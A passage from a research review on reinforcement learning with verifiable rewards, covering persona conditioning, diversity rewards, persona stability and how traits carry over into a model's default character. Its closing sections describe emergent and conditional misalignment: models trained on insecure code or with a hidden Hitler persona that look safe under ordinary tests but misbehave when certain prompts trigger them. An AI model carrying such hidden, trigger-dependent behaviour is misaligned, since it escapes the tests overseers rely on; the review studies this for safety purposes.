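| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 0.55 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| Short persona, word limit | 2.51 | 0.55 | 2.24 | 0.55 |
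| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.51 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.55 |

Personas made the wording somewhat less repetitive, but the extra detail added at most 0.04. For Llama, the word limit alone had more than three times the effect of a persona alone. Adding personas did not reduce similarity in meaning at all, as one would expect if the answers differed only in wording.

This experiment is only a rough guide to rollouts because each set of responses contained one answer to each of 100 different prompts. Most of the variety probably came from the prompts, and a persona might make a larger difference among repeated attempts at one task. But Kambhatla and colleagues also found that short and detailed personas led to more similar answers when the prompt was longer. If personas have less effect when a task is more detailed, they may have very little effect on answers to mathematics problems.

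da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, come closer to the design of a rollout group, because many personas judged the same material. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personality types into 24 personas. An 8-billion-parameter model rated the mood of 50 city photographs on a five-point scale, 50 times per persona. For a given persona and photograph, 87% of the ratings agreed with the most common one on average. This agreement says little about personas, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1 and a fixed random seed.

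Differences between personas were small. On a scale from −2 to +2, high-income personas gave an average rating of −0.04 and low-income personas −0.32, while male and female personas did not differ measurably. Persona accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but this figure understates its effect on any single photograph because the total variation also includes differences between cheerful and bleak scenes.

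Personas made the model use the middle of the scale less and lowered its agreement with human ratings. With personas, 78% of the model's ratings were at the two ends of the scale, compared with about 65% without personas and 35% for human raters. On the five-point task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives each category equal weight, was 0.309 with personas and 0.433 without. The comparison is imperfect because the baseline prompt told the model that it was "an impartial image annotator", which is itself a mild persona, and because the baseline had only five runs per photograph.

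Adding more personas may not help much. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with human data on three tasks. On a personality questionnaire, the answers of 2,058 people formed a continuous cloud, while those from 1,144 persona-conditioned runs of Qwen3-32B formed separate clusters. No model matched the human spread, and sampling more personas from the same model did not fix this. Some models varied widely, but outside the human range. Such variation is a fault in a simulated survey, but it could be an advantage in exploration, where unusual attempts are welcome if they are correct.

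Some of the contrary evidence comes from the same team that found little variation in ratings. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva and colleagues reused the 24 personas and 50 photographs, added a second model, and studied the text that accompanied each rating, which consisted of a caption, a few tags from a fixed list and a sentence justifying the rating. They found variation between personas that was mostly not visible in the ratings alone. The separation between personas was 2.3% and 3.7% for the two models' captions, but 11.7% and 25.1% for the tags and 14.9% and 30.0% for the justifications.

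They also set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise and changed only the persona's income, from low to high. One model gave 24 of the 50 photographs exactly the same caption at both incomes. Both models changed their justifications for every photograph. The average similarity between the low-income and high-income justifications was 0.61 and 0.55 for the two models, compared with 0.96 and 0.82 for the captions. Length is unlikely to explain the gap, since the first model's captions and justifications averaged 17 and 18 words.

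The instructions partly explain this result, however. The prompt asked for a caption independent of the persona and a justification in the persona's own voice. Justifications may also repeat words from the persona, which da Silva and colleagues did not remove. Even so, the differences in tags suggest that a persona can change which features of a scene the model treats as important. A developer may want that kind of diversity for open-ended tasks. The tags are weaker evidence about mathematics or code, where the question is whether the steps of the solution change.

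The best evidence on whether answers differ in method or only in wording is still Cui and colleagues' placebo comparison, although it tested strategy prompts, not personas. Salomon and colleagues' minimalist engineer persona changed the structure of Claude's programs but made them more alike. Some personas can reasonably be expected to change the method on some problems, but a developer should not assume this without counting the methods, because the measured effects are strongest where the model is free to comment and weakest where the task fixes the content.

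### Rewarding diversity directly

A developer can measure how much the rollouts differ and reward the difference, rather than rely on a condition to change the method. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DARLING, which trains a classifier to judge whether two responses mean the same thing. A rollout's diversity is the share of the other rollouts in its group that differ from it, and DARLING multiplies this share by the ordinary reward.

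Suppose eight correct rollouts split 7 to 1 between two methods. Each rollout in the majority differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 1/7. The remaining rollout differs from all the others and gets a reward of 1. The group mean is 0.25, and since DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are −0.11 and +0.75. Ordinary GRPO would give all eight an advantage of 0. If the unusual rollout were wrong, its reward would be 0, because DARLING multiplies the diversity score by the correctness score.

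The table gives averages over four competition mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base. It includes a variant that rewards unusual sequences of four words or word pieces instead of differences in meaning:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO with a reward for unusual word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

With a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points with one attempt and by 10.2 points with 128. Rewarding unusual wording worked badly because the model learned to earn the reward by switching to other languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. A persona that changes only the voice would earn the same kind of reward.

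DARLING's own classifier could make similar mistakes. For mathematics, it was trained on pairs labelled by another language model, so it may have picked up that model's errors. The improvement in pass@128 is reassuring because that metric does not depend on the classifier. The results on open-ended prompts deserve more caution because the classifier used for the reward was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. On these prompts, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING kept it at 5.49.

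Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid training a classifier by using the model's internal activations. They average the last layer's activations over all the tokens in a rollout to get a vector h, and give the rollout a bonus of

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The matrix Σ summarises the directions of all the vectors in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A rollout gets a large bonus if its vector points where few others do. In the 7–1 example, suppose each method has its own vector of length 1, the two vectors are at right angles and λ is 1. The seven common rollouts then get 1/8 each, and the unusual one gets 1/2.

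This method adds the bonus to the reward instead of multiplying the two, so an unusual wrong answer also gets some reward. That can help when every rollout fails, because the advantages are no longer all zero, but it can also reinforce nonsense. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to choose varied responses from a large pool. It helped strong models find correct answers with fewer checks, but for some weak models it had no effect or made results worse. It also didn't help with responses sampled at high temperature, and they suspect this was because incoherent text looked novel.

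Training with the bonus improved coverage. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO-trained model did in 256. Across three mathematics benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. It also outperformed a method that rewards improbable answers more, though on AIME only at 64 or more attempts. The trained model's responses were less probable under the original model, which shows that they were unusual but not that their methods were new.

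Role-play is a useful comparison because the whole group of responses shares one persona, so any diversity has to come from within the group. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare responses in pairs. A response earns a quality reward only if it wins in both orders of presentation, which removes cases where the judge merely prefers whichever response comes first. The method, PPR-GDE, then adds a reward for distance from the average embedding of a subgroup of responses. If the subgroup has a minimum spread, the method scales this reward so that the most distant response gets 1 and the closest gets 0.

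To measure diversity, the researchers clustered the embeddings of each model's responses:

| Model | Clusters before training | After GRPO | After PPR-GDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.28 | 1.98 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.08 | 2.39 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.53 | 1.39 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE lost less diversity than GRPO, but every model was most diverse before training. The ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model show how easily a diversity reward can outweigh other goals. When Cao and colleagues kept the diversity reward but replaced the pairwise judgments with ordinary scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67 and the score for staying in character fell from 4.99 to 4.22. Without the diversity reward, the number of clusters fell to 1.84 and general response quality improved slightly. Because both the reward and the cluster count use embeddings, some of the extra clusters may reflect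 differences in wording.

The simplest method changes only the first token. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began its answers to GSM8K problems with its most likely first token about 65% of the time, while the twentieth most likely had a probability of about 0.001%. Yet forcing the model to begin with the twentieth lowered accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%. Their method, REFT, randomly picks four of the 20 most likely first tokens for each problem and divides the rollouts equally among them. The model then generates the rest of each answer as usual.

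To check whether the opening affected the text after it, they removed the first token and measured the semantic diversity of the rest, which was higher than with ordinary sampling. The answers therefore differ in more than their first token, but the remaining text could still differ mainly in phrasing.

REFT improved mathematics results for models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised average pass@1 from 37.6% with GRPO to 43.8%, and pass@64 from 69.0% to 71.5%. Over 90% of the pass@1 gain comes from eight more correct answers on three small benchmarks, but Kim and No report that their main gains held across three training seeds. On GSM8K, they compared REFT with six alternatives, including varied temperatures and branching at uncertain tokens. All six beat GRPO at one and eight attempts but fell below it at 64. REFT led at all three, though its lead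 over GRPO at 64 attempts was about ten problems (99.4% to 98.6%).

When the researchers excluded the first token from the training update, ordinary GRPO hardly changed and REFT kept most of its advantage. The benefit therefore comes mostly from what the model writes after an unusual opening. REFT barely increased the time needed to generate rollouts.

### How these methods compare with conditioning

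None of these four papers compares its method with personas or strategy prompts. Li and colleagues say prompting for diversity is compatible with DARLING, but they do not test the two together.

Two sets of experiments described earlier come closest to this test, though neither counted how many different correct methods the answers used. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that numbered roles added little to a diversity reward. In the coding experiments of Szot and colleagues, their full method beat a reward for novel outputs.

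A direct test would train the same model with and without personas, and with and without a diversity reward, using equal computing time and several seeds. It should also include a placebo condition and REFT, which is a demanding baseline because it needs no written prompts and leaves no added text whose effects the developer must later transfer to the plain prompt. The main outcomes should be the effective number of correct methods and pass@256, both measured under the plain prompt after training. Judges should not be able to see which condition produced each solution.

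## How rewards for correct answers change a model's response to personas

Personas can vary the rollouts only while the model still responds to them, and RLVR may change how it responds. RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether it sounds like a carpenter's or a mathematician's. If training makes a model equally good in every role, it becomes more dependable, but the personas may no longer change how it approaches a problem.

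Oh and colleagues studied this in *PerMix-RLVR* (April 2026), a controlled experiment in training with personas. They measure a model's steadiness with a persona stability score, which divides its accuracy under the worst persona by its accuracy under the best:

stability = min(a_p) / max(a_p)

Here a_p is the accuracy under persona p. A model whose accuracy ranges from 30% to 40% has a stability of 0.75, and a model that is equally accurate under every persona has a stability of 1. The 16 test personas include a mathematical expert, a carpenter, a kindergartener and a "dumb and lazy" character.

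Oh and colleagues first compared public models on MATH-500. Qwen3-32B, whose developers used RLVR, had a stability of 0.973. Llama 3.3 70B, whose developers did not, had a stability of 0.930, and Llama 3.1 8B had 0.715. These models differ in much more than RLVR, and on the harder AIME 2024, Llama 3.3 70B was more stable than Qwen3-32B (0.714 against 0.674). A model can also become stable by imitating other models. Qwen3-4B learned from larger Qwen models without any reinforcement learning of its own, and its stability on MATH-500 was 0.974.

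On a small benchmark, chance alone can make a model look unstable. Suppose all 16 personas have a true accuracy of 24% on AIME's 30 problems, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of two points, roughly what the reported variation between runs implies. The best and worst measurements will then differ by about seven points, giving a stability of about 0.74, even though the personas have no effect.

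### RLVR as a filter on styles

To explain why RLVR might steady a model, Oh and colleagues analyse a version that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J = E[V] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

V is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, π_ref is the starting model, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises J multiplies the starting probabilities of correct responses by e^(1/β), leaves those of wrong responses unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

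Let μ be the chance of a correct answer under a given persona before training. After the multiplication, the correct responses have a total weight of e^(1/β) · μ and the wrong ones 1 − μ, so the accuracy after training is

α = e^(1/β) μ / (e^(1/β) μ + 1 − μ)

With β = 0.5, each persona's odds of success are multiplied by e^(1/β), or about 7.39. A persona that starts with a 20% success rate rises to 1.478 / 2.278, or about 65%, and one that starts at 60% rises to 4.433 / 4.833, or about 92%. The stronger persona gains less because it starts closer to 100%, and the stability score rises from 0.33 to 0.71. As β approaches zero, every persona with any chance of success approaches 100%.

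The second part of the account concerns style. Oh and colleagues suppose that the model first settles on a style s, which covers tone, vocabulary, formatting and how closely it keeps to the persona, and then reasons in that style. If μ(s) is the chance of a correct answer in style s, training multiplies the weight of the style by

1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s)

Suppose a kindergartener persona leads the model to write carefully in 20% of rollouts and in baby talk in the rest, and that careful answers are correct 80% of the time and baby-talk answers 10% of the time. With β = 0.5, the multipliers for the two styles are about 6.1 and 1.6. After rescaling, careful writing makes up 48% of rollouts, and overall accuracy rises from 24% to 70%. The shift toward careful writing accounts for less than half of that rise, since it would only bring accuracy to 44% by itself. The rest comes from better answers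 within each style.

So a model can become steadier without filtering any styles. Oh and colleagues note that their accuracy formula does not depend on the division into style and reasoning, so a higher stability score is not evidence of such filtering. The formula also describes fully optimised training on the training set's problems and personas, whereas their experiments test new ones.

### Whether style and reasoning can be separated

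The filter model assumes that a persona affects reasoning only by changing the style. Oh and colleagues call this a simplification and accept that the two are entangled in practice.

A test with single-letter answers leaves almost no room for style. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and changed one word of the persona, for example from "good student" to "bad student". They measured the probability of the correct letter as the model's next token. It was on average 0.0027 lower with negative personas than with positive ones, a statistically clear but tiny effect. To find where the effect arose, they copied internal activations from a run that gave the right answer into a run with another persona that gave a wrong one. Early layers turned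 the persona word into a richer representation, and attention layers in the middle of the network used it to shape the answer.

A persona can also change what the model decides to do. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested one persona, a professional who takes responsibility for the outcome. The persona's instructions cover decisions such as whether to ask for missing information, admit that a task is infeasible or challenge a false premise. Adding the persona helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The paper's model of this process has the same mathematical form as the style filter, in which a hidden state depends on the task and the persona, and the response depends only on the task and that state. But in *R²A* the hidden state includes goals and principles as well as tone.

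The assumption is therefore hard to test until someone defines style. If style means only tone and layout, both studies count against the assumption. If it includes the choice of approach, the model is more plausible, but then RLVR filters approaches too. With β = 0.5, an approach that works 5% of the time gets a multiplier of 1.3, while one that works 80% of the time gets 6.1. The unreliable approach becomes less likely relative to the reliable one, even if it is the only one that would solve some harder problem.

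### Training with randomly drawn personas

PerMix-RLVR adds a persona to ordinary GRPO training. For each problem, it draws one of 25 personas at random and puts it in the system prompt. All eight rollouts share that persona, much as rollouts share a template in PrAg-PO, and only correct answers earn reward. The training personas range from a chemist to Harry Potter, and none of them appears in the test set. Several also suggest a way of working, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of identity. The anxious persona's prompt, for example, asks the model to double-check every step.

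All versions started from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and were trained on GSM8K. The supervised baselines learned by imitating written solutions rather than from reward. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 under the 16 test personas. The last column gives the persona consistency score from PersonaGym, a benchmark in which other language models rate, on a five-point scale, how well a model plays its role.

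| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Mean | Stability | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Supervised, no personas | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| Supervised, personas with neutral solutions | 33.0% | 35.3% | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Supervised, personas with solutions in character | 24.8% | 41.2% | 37.4% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
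| Ordinary RLVR | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

(Some of the reported stability scores are lower than the accuracies imply. For PerMix-RLVR, 41.0 / 48.6 is 0.844. The ranking of the methods is the same either way.)

Compared with ordinary RLVR, mixing personas (PerMix-RLVR) raised the worst result by 7 points, lowered the best by 1 and left the mean almost unchanged. Most of the extra stability seems to come from a single persona. Without each method's worst persona, the other 15 average about 47.5% after PerMix-RLVR and 47.7% after ordinary RLVR.

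One sample response suggests why a persona can do so badly. The model was given the persona of a kindergartener and asked to find the distance between two points in simplest form. Before training, it replied that its teacher had taught it only the numbers 1 to 10. After ordinary RLVR, it talked about toy cars, applied Pythagoras' theorem and gave √117 without simplifying it. After PerMix-RLVR, it said that a friend who was good at maths had helped, and reached 3√13. Part of the improvement may be that the model learned to attempt problems that its persona gave it a reason to refuse.

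Supervised training can make a model more stable across personas but less accurate. The most stable model in the table learned to give neutral solutions whatever the persona, and its mean accuracy was 8 points below the untrained model's. Imitating solutions written in character improved role-play but made accuracy depend more on the persona. Only PerMix-RLVR improved stability, mean accuracy and persona consistency together. In a separate comparison, imitating Qwen3-32B's persona-conditioned solutions gave slightly higher stability (0.839) and a mean accuracy of 45.5%, but persona consistency was only 3.06.

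The differences in role-play are less certain. Every PersonaGym score in the study is a multiple of 1/32, so each is probably the average of 32 whole-number ratings, one from each of two judges for each of 16 personas. If so, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 under ordinary RLVR is only four rating points in total, and PerMix-RLVR's lead over ordinary RLVR is 11 points. Of PersonaGym's four other scores, ordinary RLVR lowered the one for speaking in character from 2.44 to 2.13 and raised the other three, and the overall average rose slightly. PerMix-RLVR scored higher than ordinary RLVR on three of the five scores and lower on the two for justifying actions in character and avoiding toxic language.

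The results on other benchmarks are mixed. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems:

| Benchmark | Mean, ordinary RLVR | Mean, PerMix-RLVR | Stability, ordinary RLVR | Stability, PerMix-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 86.4% | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 26.4% | 26.4% | 0.721 | 0.767 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.400 | 0.355 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8% | 3.8% | 0.250 | 0.200 |

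On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, every method had a stability of zero because at least one persona solved nothing. Oh and colleagues warn that the score is not very informative when success is this rare. The AIME result is more relevant to exploration because new approaches should help most on hard problems. On AIME, the model trained with mixed personas had lower mean accuracy. This is weak evidence of harm because there were only 30 problems, but it does not support the idea that the personas helped the model discover new solutions.

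The experiment shows that a model can become steadier across personas and stay in role better with almost no change in mean accuracy. It did not test exploration. Oh and colleagues scored single attempts made under personas, so their results do not measure coverage, the number of methods or transfer to the plain prompt. The reported spread is across personas, not training runs, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

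### Equal accuracy does not mean equal methods

Personas with a stability score of 1 can produce very different amounts of exploration. Suppose a mathematician persona and a carpenter persona each solve 50 of 100 problems. Their stability score is 1 whether they solve the same 50 or different halves that together cover all 100. Even when they solve the same problems, one might use algebra and the other geometry.

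Under the theory behind PerMix-RLVR, these differences can survive training. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct responses under a persona doesn't change. If the carpenter persona used geometry in 80% of its correct solutions before training, it would still do so afterwards. In practice, however, the sampling feedback described at the start could push every persona towards the same method.

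The kindergartener's answers are a small example of steadiness without variety in method. The two trained models gave different explanations, but both subtracted the coordinates, squared the differences, added them and took the square root. Counting the different correct methods used under each persona before and after training would show whether the personas still add variety.

### Why models stay in role less well

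Ordinary RLVR could weaken some roles because it gives no reward for a response that is faithful to the persona but wrong. A convincing kindergartener, for example, can't simplify a square root. Oh and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness to personas and fidelity to them. In their comparison of public models, a judge found Llama 3.1 8B more like a kindergartener than Qwen3-32B in 50% of pairs and less like one in 33%. This comparison covers only one persona and two very different models, so it does not establish that RLVR caused the difference.

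Better-controlled evidence comes from instructions about format and wording. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese, to 420 mathematics prompts. After GRPO training on mathematics, four base models became more accurate but followed every constraint in a prompt less often. The largest drop, from 16.0% to 10.5% of prompts, was in a 7-billion-parameter model whose average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 28.4%. The other three models' rates fell by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, or two to eight prompts.

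Longer reasoning may be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, instruction-following rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model was apparently able to follow many of the instructions it had not followed before. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) reports a similar problem with role-play. Across 17 models, asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to lower scores on four of six benchmarks, partly because the responses became more formal and structured.

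A model may also lose the ability to tell what a role requires. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism, then told them to answer from the other side. The models got worse at this as training continued. On most of the questions where they failed, they also couldn't identify which of two answers matched the requested view. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability. The study used supervised learning and learning from human preferences, not RLVR, but the same test would work for personas. A developer could show the model two solutions and ask which one a carpenter would have written.

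### Rewarding the role itself

Developers can change the trade-off by choosing what to reward. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models better at following instructions while maintaining their reasoning performance. Several teams have done something similar for role-play.

Consistency with a persona can itself be the reward. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a patient, a student or a conversation partner. A language model scored each line for consistency with the persona description and with earlier lines. Training on these scores reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. A language model also scored the final results, but the researchers had compared their measures with human judgments.

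Adding a role-play reward to GRPO is not always enough, because GRPO only compares rollouts with one another. Suppose a model usually scores 0.7 for staying in character, but all eight rollouts for one prompt score between 0.3 and 0.4. GRPO still reinforces the ones closest to 0.4. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each rollout's score for staying in character with the running average for that character, so all eight would count as poor. It compares task scores separately, within the group. It also adds to each group one response written without the character's description, as a negative example.

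Their results for Qwen3-8B on CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark, show that an average can hide a decline in one measure. Ordinary GRPO with role-play rewards raised the overall score from 3.70 to 3.83 but lowered one measure of consistency with the character's attributes from 4.56 to 4.19. CRPO, also trained with role-play rewards, raised the two scores to 4.04 and 4.99. Several other reinforcement learning methods also raised the attribute score, so the drop is not a general effect of reinforcement learning.

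Different parts of a role can also conflict. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that long answers with bullet points score well for knowledge of the character but often break its style. Adding the scores together hides this, because an answer strong on knowledge and weak on style can get the same total as one with the opposite strengths. MOA therefore concentrates on one score at a time, choosing the one that has improved most relative to its recent trend, and ignores rollouts that conflict with it. It beat ordinary GRPO on most measures in two role-play benchmarks.

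None of these role-play rewards requires the model to solve a task in a new way, so with one added to RLVR, the model might keep the bookkeeper's voice but use the standard method in every bookkeeper rollout.

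## Testing which traits carry over to the model's default character

A persona that helps a model solve problems can also change how the model behaves. The bookkeeper persona might bring a useful way of counting, but also traits (general tendencies that appear across many tasks) such as fussiness, deference to clients or a habit of covering up mistakes. The developer wants the model to keep the way of counting, but not the cover-ups, when it is prompted without a persona. Rewarding correct answers can reinforce both.

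### Characters and motives

Anthropic's persona selection model is one explanation of why models acquire traits along with skills. On this account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer during its first training on text, and later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, as the default character. If training then rewards an unusual behaviour, the model may shift towards the kind of character that would behave that way and take on that character's other traits. Interpretability researchers have also found a direction in a model's internal activations, which they call the Assistant Axis, that indicates how close the model is to its default character.

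Some alignment researchers build on this account to argue that reinforcement learning explores motives as well as actions. They use "motive" to mean an internal feature that describes the writer more than the situation and helps cause the output, without making any claim about feelings. In a negotiation game, for example, an agent can close the same deal through honest collaboration, flattery or veiled threats. If the reward depends only on the deal, all three approaches earn nearly the same reward, although they could lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Personas widen this search because each one may bring its own motives. For example, a careful bookkeeper and a trader who guesses what the checker wants can both answer 252 and earn the same reward.

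The proponents also see an opportunity in shaping motives. Forbidding a rewarded action pushes the model to find a way around the ban, whereas encouraging a better motive for the same action need not reduce reward. They admit that the evidence is only suggestive. No experiment cleanly separates the effects of shaping motives and shaping actions, and several of their assumptions are untested. The persona account may also matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that start from random weights can learn superhuman play without human examples, so long training could produce behavior that has little to do with any character.

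### How a trait can rise without a reward of its own

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact account of how training changes a trait that the reward ignores. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that an evaluator can score from the text alone, the average level T changes by

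ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user, and an update makes those responses 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so flattery rises from 50% to 55%. (Traits measured from internal activations need a second term, because the way the model represents the trait can also change.)

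In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, Soubki and colleagues gave some responses a trait that had no effect on reward. GRPO made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good answers and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. A trait that no response showed could not change. This last result matters most for personas, because a persona can make the model produce a trait that it almost never shows with the plain prompt, which gives training something to select.

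They also trained a 500-million-parameter model with GRPO on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and only correct answers earned reward. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Each condition had three runs, and the changes matched the equation closely, as expected, because the equation is an identity and could fail only through sampling error. Following a hint that is often right also helps the model earn reward, so this trait was reinforced more because it was useful than because it happened to accompany correct answers.

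### One training prompt or many

Including an instruction that asks for a trait in the training prompt can keep that trait out of the default character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using supervised training on GPT-4.1. They rewrote answers to school mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers without an added instruction, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat prompts. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish," the trained model answered in English once that instruction was removed, still often in capitals. Training with an instruction to capitalise instead produced Spanish answers with almost no capitals.

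This probably happens because the instruction leaves the model little to learn. The loss on a Spanish word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If p is 0.01 under the plain prompt, the loss is 4.6 and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If the instruction has already raised p to 0.98, the loss is 0.02 and there is almost no push. A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found supporting evidence in four other supervised settings. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect better against learning it, although the relationship was noisy.

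An identity alone can keep a trait out of the model's default character if the model already associates the identity with that trait. Tan and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers under one of the two names. Using Bob kept Spanish out of the default about as well as an explicit instruction did, but using Alice was less effective at keeping out capitals. This is the closest of their experiments to a persona, and it suggests that training under a persona can keep the traits a model associates with it out of the default, though not reliably.

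The same mechanism can also suppress traits the developer wants. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a trait conditionalized when the model shows it much more strongly with some feature of the training prompt than without that feature. They repeated seven supervised experiments, adding a fixed inoculation prompt, thousands of rewordings of it, or an irrelevant text. Some of the irrelevant texts were personas, such as "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York."

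In one experiment, researchers trained a model on answers in capitalised French and wanted it to keep only the French. Training with a single fixed instruction to write in capitals suppressed both traits when the model was tested without the instruction. Training with thousands of rewordings of the instruction brought back the French and left the capitals suppressed. This was the best result, and in most of the other experiments rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait. Training with a fixed irrelevant text also weakened at least one trait in most experiments, but with capitalised Spanish it made the traits carry over more. Most conditions had only one training run, and the models were fairly small.

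If every example of a trait comes with the same prompt text, the model can learn to show the trait only when that text is present. Varying the text makes it a less dependable cue, so the trait is more likely to enter the model's default character, whether or not the developer wants it there.

### Suppressed traits can return

A trait may persist even if it doesn't appear in tests under the plain prompt. Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model behaved well under ordinary tests. With other system prompts, up to 31% of its answers were misaligned, and even harmless prompts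 such as "You are a truthful assistant" brought back some of the behaviour. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A second experiment used an unwanted persona. Among about 3,000 harmless examples, 90 had answers that matched Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained model named itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every prompt. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when they tested without a system prompt. When they restored the instruction, the model named itself as Hitler close to 100% of the time. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 90% in others. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters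 also triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt had a much narrower set of triggers, so these rates are examples, not typical values.

Adding harmless training data can hide a trait in a similar way. GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. When the researchers asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

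Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will trigger a trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are more likely to bring a trait back when they produce internal activations like those of the training prompt. A developer who tests only close rewordings of the training prompt could therefore miss a trigger that looks unrelated to it.

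Stratified inoculation narrows the set of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait by also training the model on safe answers under other prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues used 5,000 training examples in each of five supervised settings. Of these, 3,750 paired the inoculation prompt with answers that had both the wanted and the unwanted trait. The other 1,250 reused 250 answers that had only the wanted trait, paired with neutral prompts, irrelevant statements and two kinds of prompt that contradicted the inoculation prompt.

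Under prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, the model then showed it no more often, on average, than a model trained only on safe answers. It also kept more of the wanted trait than a model trained with standard inoculation. Using one neutral prompt for all the safe answers recovered the wanted trait about as well, but the unwanted trait appeared more often, so varying the prompts helped suppress it.

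Dymkiewicz and colleagues also deliberately put some answers in the wrong group. Treating unsafe answers as safe quickly brought the unwanted trait back, but treating safe answers as unsafe did little harm. An answer should therefore keep the inoculation prompt when a classifier is unsure about it.

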